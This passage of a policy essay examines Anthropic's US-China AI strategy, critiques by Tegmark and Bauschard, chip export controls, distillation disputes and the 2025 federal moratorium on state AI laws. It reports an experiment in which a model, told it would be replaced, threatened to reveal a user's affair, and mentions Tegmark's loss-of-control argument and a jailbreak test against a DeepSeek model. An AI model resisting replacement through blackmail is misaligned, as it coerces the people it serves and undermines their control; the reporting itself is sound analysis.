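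The hardest claim to defend is that outsiders will want to join. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, supports the strategy and says China would receive AI's civilian benefits only if it stopped its aggression towards Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. In Corr's account, AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and citizens would build a movement for democratic reform. Most Chinese people might well gain from this bargain, but the Communist Party would have to accept it, and that would mean agreeing to its own removal. Corr also wanted the G7 and NATO to set up a joint AI task force within months, so even a strong supporter of the plan saw a need for an institution to run it.

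Nuclear history offers some evidence of how a rival reacts to a large lead. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed the Baruch Plan. An international authority would control dangerous nuclear work and punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb three years later. In 1964 it also turned down an American offer to freeze both sides' missile numbers, which would have left it far behind. The two countries agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up.

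This counts against Anthropic's view that safety talks with China have the best prospects when the United States has a large lead. The weaker side may see any agreement made then as locking in its weakness. Anthropic could fairly answer that AI, unlike a bomb, can help its owner build its successor, so a lead in AI might grow where the nuclear lead shrank. It also expects a lead to make America a more attractive partner for third countries, whose support would strengthen the lead. Attracting those countries seems more plausible than winning over Beijing, though Anthropic also describes a future in which much of the developing world adopts cheap, good enough Chinese models.

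### Tegmark's objection that nobody would control the winner

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who also runs an AI safety group there, attacked the strategy within days of its publication. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he called the entente a delusion and focused on an assumption missing from the four claims, that the winner of the race will be able to control what it has built.

Tegmark argued that AGI would probably arrive before anyone knew how to do that. Most of the work that companies call alignment, he wrote, trains language models not to say bad things, which may do nothing to change a model's goals. He compared it to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory, code and other tools, and thought research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan.

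From this he distinguished an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from what he called a suicide race, in which both lose if either one finishes. He thought the entente would virtually guarantee that China raced too, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety. He noted that Amodei accepted the danger of losing control and disagreed only about whether it would happen. A month later, according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), Tegmark argued that no government, including China's, had an incentive to build something that would take away its power.

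Tegmark's conclusion depends on how likely the loss of control is. Suppose the chance is 30% no matter who builds the system, and China will finish regardless. If the United States stops, the 30% danger remains, and China wins in the other 70% of cases. Stopping alone then looks worse than racing, even for an American government that would gladly accept a mutual halt. A country should refuse to play whatever its rival does only if the chance is close to 100%. At lower odds, the two need an agreement and some way to check on each other. One reader commented under Tegmark's post that the winning move is agreement, which is quite different from not playing.

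Tegmark's alternative starts with national rules instead of a world agency, much as Anthropic's approach does. Each country would adopt AI safety standards out of self-interest, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. Companies could freely develop what he calls tool AI, meaning controllable systems that help with specific goals. They could not build or release AGI until they had shown quantitatively that it was safe, as jet engine makers must show a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. The United States and China would then have reason to align their rules and would jointly press other countries to follow, so China would be a partner in this step instead of a target.

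Amodei comes closest to an answer with the argument he had made to the Senate, that a lead gives America "breathing room" for safety. He repeated it in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, but added that the attempt might be futile. Anthropic makes a related argument about companies, which it expects to test models less before release when Chinese competitors are close behind.

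Both men think a close race is dangerous. Tegmark wants to stop it, and Amodei wants to get far enough ahead to slow down. Amodei's approach works only if the leader uses its lead to work on safety, and his 2024 strategy gives it reasons not to. Scaling quickly is how the coalition gets its military superiority and the benefits it offers other countries for their support. A company that sells AI models also profits from scaling quickly. Tegmark raised the possibility of a self-serving motive, with a comparison to tobacco and oil companies, but did not pursue it. If his view of control is right, the motive hardly matters, and a 12-month American lead would affect only where the disaster began.

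### Bauschard's question about the lead

Two years later, Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, made a different criticism. Amodei had written in a later essay that Chinese projects with a lead would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Responding in *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) thinks Amodei asserts this more than he shows it. Bauschard does accept that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need strong AI to defend themselves.

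He mainly objects that "leading in AI" could mean many things. One country might have the best model on mathematics tests while another has more AI in its factories, and the best model in September may be second best in October. He argues that what matters is a specific difference in what one side can do to the other. If China could attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor repair, that would be a serious advantage, unlike a higher place on a leaderboard. He also points out that drones need minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers, and that by available estimates the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China.

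Anthropic had already answered part of this in May. It divided the competition into four fronts: the capability of the best models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and each country's political stability through the economic upheaval. It ranked capability first but conceded that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. It also described the competition as an ongoing contest for advantage, not a race with a finish line. This explains what a lead is more clearly than Amodei has in his essays.

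Anthropic also had an example that comes close to meeting Bauschard's test. In April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and chain them together into an attack. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argued that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. This shows that a few months' head start can matter in cybersecurity, but not that it can matter for drones or armies. Their software still needs hardware to run, which makes Anthropic's claim that a military could field new abilities "in weeks, not years" harder to believe in their case.

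Bauschard's other main argument is that a large lead could provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they believed that American companies were close to AGI. An overwhelming American lead would make them think they were running out of time to act. Anthropic, by contrast, calls such an advantage a "powerful deterrent to aggression".

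Deterrence is plausible once a lead is secure, but the danger Bauschard describes comes earlier, while the other side still thinks it can change the outcome. CNAS, an American think tank, already recommends that Washington run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets there first. Chinese planners have presumably considered the same options against the United States.

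## Controls on the export of AI chips

The entente that Amodei proposed in 2024 depends on keeping advanced chips from China, which the United States was already trying to do at the time. Since January 2025, Anthropic has pressed Washington for stricter export controls through essays, formal comments and testimony to Congress. This is probably its most consistent request.

### How the controls work

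The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licences. It scores each chip by its total processing performance, which is the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Anyone who wants to sell China a chip that scores above 4,800 needs a licence, and until 2026 BIS's default was to refuse. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. Its successor, the H100, scores nearly 16,000.

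Nvidia responded by designing chips that complied with the rules. The October 2022 version applied only to chips that could also exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower links. BIS extended the rules to cover such chips in October 2023. Nvidia then produced the H20, which has about half the limiting score but reads from its memory faster than an H100 does. Its low score made it weak for training models, but it was good for serving them to customers because a chip running a finished model spends much of its time waiting for memory.

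The Entity List restricts buyers instead of products. Sellers need a licence to send a listed company almost anything American, and Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, has been on the list since 2019. But a listed company could buy through a subsidiary that wasn't on the list. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee titled *AI and the American Dream*, David Feith (2026) says that in 2025 the Commerce Department briefly extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one, then shelved the change when Beijing threatened to retaliate. Feith worked on technology and China in both Trump administrations and strongly supports the controls.

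The rules also cover chip-making machines. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light, and since 2019 the Dutch government, at American urging, has kept ASML from selling them to China. Chinese factories use older machines, which have to expose the finest layers several times and so produce fewer good chips. The United States restricts many of these older machines too, but Dutch and Japanese suppliers still sell China tools, parts and servicing that American firms cannot. Feith thinks these sales may matter more than sales of chips, since a machine lets China make its own chips for years.

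The controls have two other gaps that don't depend on allies. Smugglers buy chips through companies in third countries and send them on to China. Chinese companies can also legally rent chips in foreign data centres, because the controls cover chip sales but not chip use. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, train their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia.

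### The DeepSeek essay

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning problems. DeepSeek reported spending only about $6 million to train the model on which R1 was built. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, and many people concluded that the export controls had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls now mattered more.

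He started by observing that models improve smoothly as developers spend more on training. In his made-up example, a $1 million model might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result for less, and he guessed that this was cutting the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold a year.

Amodei used this to estimate what DeepSeek should have spent. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of its best models at the time, nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. Ordinary progress would by then have made an equally good model three or four times cheaper. DeepSeek's base model, V3, was not as good, and Amodei allowed another factor of two for that, so a cost about eight times lower would have been normal. Eight times DeepSeek's $6 million is $48 million,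 roughly what Anthropic had paid. He concluded that DeepSeek was on the trend, and that the new development was that a Chinese company had been first to show the expected saving.

The $6 million also covered only one training run. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, and Amodei guessed that the big American companies had only two or three times as many.

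His argument depends on the claim that cheaper training doesn't make chips less important. In his illustration, a company with a $100 million budget solves 60% of the tasks and one with a $10 million budget solves 40%. If both learn to train ten times more efficiently, they reach 80% and 60%. Both still spend their full budgets, because a better model is worth far more than the savings, so the company with more compute stays 20 points ahead.

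I find no fault in this as an account of who leads, but it is less useful for judging danger, because the smaller company can now build what only the larger one could build before. If the worry is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, better methods will eventually let the smaller company build such a model, and the controls only delay it. Amodei was mostly concerned with military dominance, where relative strength matters more.

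Dario Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. If China could get millions of chips, he thought, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its industry and talent into military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and they might keep their lead by using AI to build better AI. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting that many chips.

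Amodei accepted that smugglers could move tens of thousands of chips. He wrote that a trade worth $1 billion can be hidden, but that one worth $10 billion or $100 billion is hard to hide. He also wanted the government to ban exports of the H20, which were still legal. In a footnote he said the aim was not to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine, but hospitals and armies can use the same chips, so the controls restrict both.

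### The Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which expanded limits on China and a few other countries into a worldwide system. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes rules on who could import advanced chips, how many, where they could go and how the owners had to secure them. Close allies faced few limits, adversaries faced strict ones, and most of the world was in a middle tier with caps on how many chips it could buy.

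Anthropic's March 2025 submission for the White House's AI Action Plan asked for tighter chip controls and more energy for data centres. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* reported that the submission did not cite the Diffusion Rule and that Microsoft and Nvidia took a different view of controls. Eight weeks later, Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) defended the rule. It urged the government to keep the rule in force but amend it, because Chinese firms were stockpiling chips ahead of the May deadline.

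Anthropic asked for a lower limit on the number of chips that middle-tier buyers could order without a licence. The limit was 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, and Anthropic wanted to stop smugglers from placing many orders just below it. The company also asked for more money for BIS and for restrictions on exporting the weights (the files that hold what a model has learned) of certain models. In 2026 the government restricted some of Anthropic's own models.

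Its most interesting request was that countries with a high risk of smuggling sign an agreement with the United States government before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. They would have to align their export rules with Washington's, act against smuggling and remote access, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. Other middle-tier countries could get more chips by signing such an agreement. This is close to the nuclear bargain of access in exchange for checks, except that each country would make its own agreement with the United States, and Washington would judge whether the country had complied.

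The comment's evidence on smuggling was uneven. Anthropic mentioned processors hidden in a fake pregnancy bump, but the article it cited describes about 200 Intel processors for ordinary PCs. It called a shipment of 53,000 chips worth $12 million a major operation, but that is about $226 a chip, when an H100 cost over $20,000. Nvidia publicly dismissed the bump story and another about chips packed with live lobsters as "tall tales". A case in Singapore, where prosecutors were investigating $390 million of servers that may have gone to DeepSeek, was much more relevant.

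Other companies wanted the rule gone. *America Last* (2025), by Oracle, one of the largest American cloud providers, called it "simply incomprehensible and unworkable" and warned that it would help China win over the same countries.

The Trump administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and did not formally replace it. Feith thinks there were some good reasons for this, but the older ban on selling advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had become part of the rule, so it apparently lapsed too. For about a year, Chinese subsidiaries in places like Malaysia and Singapore seem to have been able to buy servers full of Nvidia's newest chips, until BIS issued guidance against it on 31 May 2026. This lapse is a good example of why Anthropic had asked the government not to pause the rule while changing it.

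Anthropic's request on the H20 also succeeded only briefly. The administration stopped sales in April 2025 but reversed itself three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). When the Action Plan came out that July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed much of it and again asked for strict export controls.

### Selling the H200

On 2 December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified to a Senate subcommittee. President Trump had said the previous month that China would not get Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) asked the government to hold back the slightly older H200 as well. He predicted that relaxing the controls would look as foolish in hindsight as letting China into the World Trade Organization. He also called for countrywide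 bans on selling chip-making machines to China, limits on remote access, and voluntary standards on trustworthy AI among allies.

Six days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. The H200 scores about the same as the H100, which is more than three times the original limit. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences case by case for chips scoring below 21,000. Blackwell chips score about 40,000, so they remained ineligible. At the World Economic Forum that month, Amodei called the decision crazy and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

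Few chips had been exported, which makes the comparison harder to defend. Feith said none had reached China by April, and thought Beijing's resistance might matter as much as American caution. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August Beijing allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

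The licensing then came under attack. Kessler had been pressing his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. One approval went to New Matrix, a Beijing firm with an empty office and ties to a blacklisted company, according to New York Times reporting relayed in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). By December Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 under licence.

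### Three bills in Congress

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic asked policymakers to stop chip smuggling, close off foreign data centres to Chinese developers and tighten the limits on chip-making machines. Three bills in Congress cover much the same ground, and Anthropic supports them:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban the sale of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The current version also deals with Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.
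- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chip-making machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allies would have 150 days to align their own rules. If they did not, the United States would apply its law to their machines, on the grounds that they contain American technology.

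*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) gives these terms as of 4 December 2026. Lawmakers plan to pass all three as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for over half a century. Senator Jim Banks got his OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version in July (*Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, WBIW, 2026). By October, the House had passed its own defence bill and the Senate's armed services committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. The last obstacle in the negotiations was getting the approval of Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which he gave on 3 December (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). Neither chamber had yet voted on the combined text.

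The OVERWATCH Act gives Anthropic less than Chhabra requested. It turns the existing policy on Blackwell chips into law, but H200 sales could continue under licence unless Congress stepped in each time.

Amodei promised members of the coalition full authority over their own affairs, but the MATCH Act would override the Dutch government if it disagreed with Washington for more than 150 days. The Netherlands thinks the bill goes too far and would hurt European industry (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). An earlier draft would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators have softened the bill to require American permission instead. The Chinese government has denounced all three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

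### Whether the controls have worked

The evidence is strongest on Chinese chip production. Huawei's Ascend 910, from 2019, did slightly more work per watt than Nvidia's A100, from 2020. In 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, which had made the Ascend 910. According to Anthropic's comment on the Diffusion Rule, Huawei's best chip had improved by only 14% by 2024 and did half as much work per watt as Nvidia's. China can partly make up for this with electricity. According to Chhabra, it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. But China also makes far fewer chips. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, about 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million estimated for the United States.

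Training compute has also diverged. Anthropic cited an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that since late 2021 the compute used to train leading models had grown about fivefold a year for American models and about threefold for Chinese ones. At those rates, the ratio between them would grow more than fourfold in three years. Some of this may reflect how much more money American companies could raise, but Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has named the embargo on advanced chips as his company's main constraint.

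Smuggling has been much worse than Amodei expected. Feith cites Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. At the price implied by Anthropic's comment, about $23,500 each, the middle estimate is worth around $15 billion. This figure is crude because newer chips give more compute for the money, but it is well above the $10 billion that Amodei had thought would be hard to hide. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a large server maker, over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion of servers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

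Epoch AI's middle estimate was about a third of all the compute in China, which implies a total of about two million H100-equivalents. Amodei had said that the future depended on whether China could get "millions of chips". China probably had them by the end of 2025, though they were spread across many companies and no single developer had nearly that many. Neither of the two worlds he described fits this result very well, because China has much less compute than the United States but enough to stay close.

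In January 2025 Amodei judged that DeepSeek's V3 performed close to American models seven to ten months older. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated the American lead at "at least several months". These estimates are rough, but they don't suggest that a growing gap in compute has widened the gap in ability.

Anthropic blames loopholes in the controls for the narrow gap between American and Chinese AI. It may be right, but its explanation would fit almost any outcome, since a wide gap would be taken as evidence that the controls work and a narrow one as evidence that they need tightening. China's access to compute is a fairer test. By that measure, the controls have kept China short of chips, but it still has enough to compete.

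### Copying models instead of buying chips

Companies can get around the controls with few chips through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The answers are text, so no goods have to pass through customs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

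In its May paper, Anthropic asked Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal and the government to help American companies share information about them. It also expected tighter chip controls to help, because a company still needs a lot of compute to train on what it has copied. The White House published a memo on distillation in April, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill, but Feith complained in June that the government had done little beyond naming and shaming.

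Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticizes Anthropic's position in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, his newsletter on Chinese AI. He questions whether a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated books is the right one to complain about copying. He also cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's warning that Anthropic's broad language could harm American developers. Lambert's concern is the more practical one, because researchers everywhere train small models on the outputs of larger ones, and a law would have to distinguish this from large-scale extraction through fake accounts. Training on outputs also works better the more freely American companies sell access to their models, and they have a strong commercial incentive to sell it.

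### Time to spend on safety

Amodei hoped that a lead over China would give America "breathing room" for safety. The May 2026 paper adds that a close race could make governments as well as companies less careful, because governments would hesitate to pass rules that might slow their own side down.

The paper also argues that who leads in AI matters for safety. Only three of 13 leading Chinese AI developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The US government's AI testing centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

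These figures are a good reason to worry about Chinese models, especially since their developers often release the weights publicly. But they don't show that a longer lead would make American companies more careful. Ding doubts that it would, citing a theoretical paper in which adding competitors made a race riskier in some conditions and safer in others. That paper is weak evidence either way, because it is about the number of teams, not the size of the lead.

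A bigger difficulty is that Anthropic's closest competitors are American. In the paper's optimistic scenario for 2028, every company at the frontier is based in the United States. OpenAI and Google would still be as close behind Anthropic as before, even if DeepSeek had fallen far back. A lead over China gives the United States time, but a company that used that time to slow down alone would lose ground to its American rivals, so the argument works only if domestic rules bind all the American companies.

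People who support chip controls don't necessarily support domestic AI rules. Feith told the Senate that export controls are fully compatible with "light-touch" regulation at home, and he gave military and economic reasons for the controls. Many of the politicians who want to keep chips from China would probably use the extra time to speed up AI development.

The controls may also make later cooperation harder. Ding thinks stricter limits will undermine it, particularly if chips become a way to check what developers are doing. American engineers could build such checks into Nvidia's chips, but China would not be using those chips if it had switched to Huawei's. Amodei has since also treated the controls as something to bargain with, which works only as long as China still wants the chips.

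### The case for selling

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang started from the principle that America is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. He also said that America should always get the best chips first and have more of them than anyone else, so he was not arguing for unlimited sales. In 2025 he had more bluntly called the controls a failure that had encouraged Chinese competitors.

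Officials who favoured sales made a similar case. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to become addicted to American technology. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, worried that a complete ban would give Huawei the whole Chinese market and the profits to compete abroad. The argument is that software written for Nvidia chips is hard to move to other chips, so a country that keeps buying from Nvidia has less reason to develop its own.

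Chhabra's testimony reads like a reply to Lutnick. He said that the only addiction the Chinese Communist Party would accept was other countries' addiction to Chinese products. He expected China to buy American chips only until it could make its own, as he thought it had done with mobile networks.

The H200 case partly supports both sides. By restricting imports, Beijing showed that it also thought American chips would hold back Chinese ones, so Lutnick and Sacks were roughly right about the mechanism. But the restrictions also showed that Beijing would not allow the dependence on American chips that they hoped for. James reported that domestic chips were taking over the Chinese market even as the first H200s arrived.

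It is harder to tell whether the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. ASML thinks the MATCH Act would, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 快科技. ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China, so it has an interest in opposing the Act, but it also knows the machines better than anyone. Feith answers that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric cars and drones without any comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance in chips is older than the 2022 rules. I think he is right that Beijing would have tried anyway, but his case is weaker for Chinese companies. The controls give a Chinese factory a reason to try unproven local machines, which it has little reason to do while it can buy Dutch ones.

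Ding's version of the argument depends on how quickly AI changes the balance of power. If that takes ten years or more, as it did with electricity and other general-purpose technologies, then delaying China by a few years does not make up for leaving it with its own chip industry, which future controls could not reach. If it takes two or three years, the delay is worth much more. One of Ding's readers objected that he had not taken rapid progress seriously, and the advances of 2026 seem to support the reader. Still, Amodei's predicted date did slip from 2026–2027 to 2028, and Ding jokes that transformative AI is always two years away. Ding's point about adoption is stronger, because armies and factories take years to reorganise around a new technology even when the technology itself improves in months.

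### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic would gain from most of what it asks for. Its proposals would hold back its Chinese competitors and protect its product from distillation. In its comment on the Diffusion Rule, Anthropic also complained that American developers could not get enough chips, so it might buy any chip that Nvidia can't sell to China or a middle-tier country. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summed up the DeepSeek essay as a case for living under all-powerful American-owned AI instead of the Chinese kind.

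Amodei denied in that essay that controls were a way to "duck the competition", and said that American companies would still have to build better models. The company's main answer came from Chhabra, who said that Anthropic had put national security ahead of near-term profit in September 2025, when it stopped selling to companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are in China or other restricted countries. Amodei later estimated the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. Anthropic's sales were then running at about $5 billion a year, so this was a real sacrifice, although it also made distillation harder and did not hurt the company's relations with its US government customers.

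Criticizing Nvidia carried a different risk, because Nvidia had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and supplies some of the chips Anthropic uses. Two weeks after the agreement, Chhabra asked the Senate to stop Nvidia from selling the H200 to China, and Amodei made his North Korea comparison the following month. A company concerned only with short-term profits would probably have kept quiet.

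Nvidia's interest is at least as plain. It still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its most recent quarter, according to Faisal, and it lobbied successfully against an earlier bill to restrict its sales in 2025. At the hearing on 3 December, Banks accused it of spending $5 million on that campaign and asked Huang why he now supported the new bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked how Huang had spent years raising his company's profits at the expense of national security, and why the government had let him (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

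## Opposition to a federal ban on state AI laws

Anthropic hopes that chip controls will give the United States time to make AI safer, but that time will do little good without rules that bind every American developer. In 2025 most of the country's AI rules were state laws, because Congress had passed few. That spring, Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on enforcing the state laws. Anthropic opposed the ban, although it too would rather have one strong national standard than fifty state ones.

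### What the moratorium would have done

The House of Representatives included the moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's package of tax and spending cuts, which it passed by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The moratorium's text, reprinted in Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing existing or new laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

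The ban defined an automated decision system very broadly, to include any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. Software that screens job applicants or sets insurance premiums would probably have qualified. The ban would have blocked Colorado's general AI law and many narrower state rules on particular uses, according to MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*.

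States could still have enforced criminal penalties and laws whose main purpose was to help people adopt AI. MultiState thought that generally applicable laws would survive too, such as a ban on fraud that treats AI like any other tool. This was less certain because the House joined its conditions with "and", so a law without criminal penalties apparently had to promote AI as well as treat it like other technology. A court might have allowed ordinary laws to stand by deciding that they didn't regulate AI, but that would have required litigation.

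### From the House to a 99 to 1 defeat

Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions from such bills if they are mainly about something other than the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore linked the moratorium to federal broadband funding.

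The programme Cruz chose had already committed $42.45 billion to the states, and his version added $500 million for states that agreed not to enforce AI laws. He said that only states taking the new money would face restrictions, according to The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper. In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock and Arnold (2025) disagreed, pointing to a separate clause that let the Commerce Department take back earlier awards as well. A state that accepted some of the new money and later broke the terms, even by accident, could lose its whole broadband grant. Averaged over 50 states, the new money was $10 million per state and the old money about $850 million.

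Bullock and Arnold also thought a state could become bound by the moratorium without taking any new money. If the department withdrew the state's old grant for another reason, such as poor performance, the state would have to accept the moratorium to get the money back. They expected that private companies could also sue to block state laws, so a state could not rely on a lenient commerce secretary.

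The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, accepted Cruz's version. But state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about the ban's effect on state laws that protect children and musicians. She and Cruz agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt some of those laws. Critics said that states still could not enforce the exempted laws if they put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

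Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in proposing to remove the whole provision. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Trump signed the budget bill three days later without the moratorium.

The moratorium had more support than the 99–1 vote to remove it suggests. Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that Cruz himself voted to remove it, and he claimed that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. Once she withdrew, its other supporters had little reason to vote for a measure that would lose. Pre-emption came back within months, which would be hard to explain if 99 senators had rejected the idea itself.

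### Amodei's argument

Amodei had published his objections in the New York Times on 5 June 2025, while the Senate was considering the ten-year version of the moratorium. According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, he called the motives behind it understandable, because a patchwork of state laws could be burdensome and might make it harder to compete with China. But he thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that nobody could say what the country would need in ten years.

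He also objected that the ban came without a federal plan. He said it would produce "the worst of both worlds", because states could not act and there would be no national policy. To show why somebody had to be able to act, he described an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model access to a fictional user's emails. When the user said he was going to replace the model, it threatened to reveal his affair.

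Amodei proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Developers of the most powerful models would have to adopt and publish policies for testing them and explain how they planned to reduce the risks. They would also have to report what they had done in response to the tests before releasing a model. He thought this would give Congress the information it needed to decide whether to go further. In the meantime, states could pass narrow transparency laws, which the federal standard could later replace.

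Amodei was willing to give up state transparency laws in return for a national one, so he was not defending the right of states to regulate AI as a matter of principle. He asked for little in return, and in hindsight probably too little. A year later Anthropic decided that transparency alone was no longer enough. If Congress had accepted his offer in 2025, it might have displaced the state laws and then taken years to pass anything stronger. Amodei's own point about AI's rapid progress counts against any federal law that stops states from responding, even one he would have welcomed at the time.

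### The case for one national rule

Sam Altman of OpenAI told Cruz at a hearing in May 2025 that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of rules. States had nearly 100 AI laws in force by July and were considering almost 1,000 more, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Most state bills never become law, but a company selling software across the country has to track them all and adjust its product or paperwork for each one that passes.

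Such costs are hardest on small firms. Figuring out what a new Colorado law requires takes about as much legal work for a company with 20 employees as for one with 20,000, but the larger company can spread the bill over far more sales. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of causing a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

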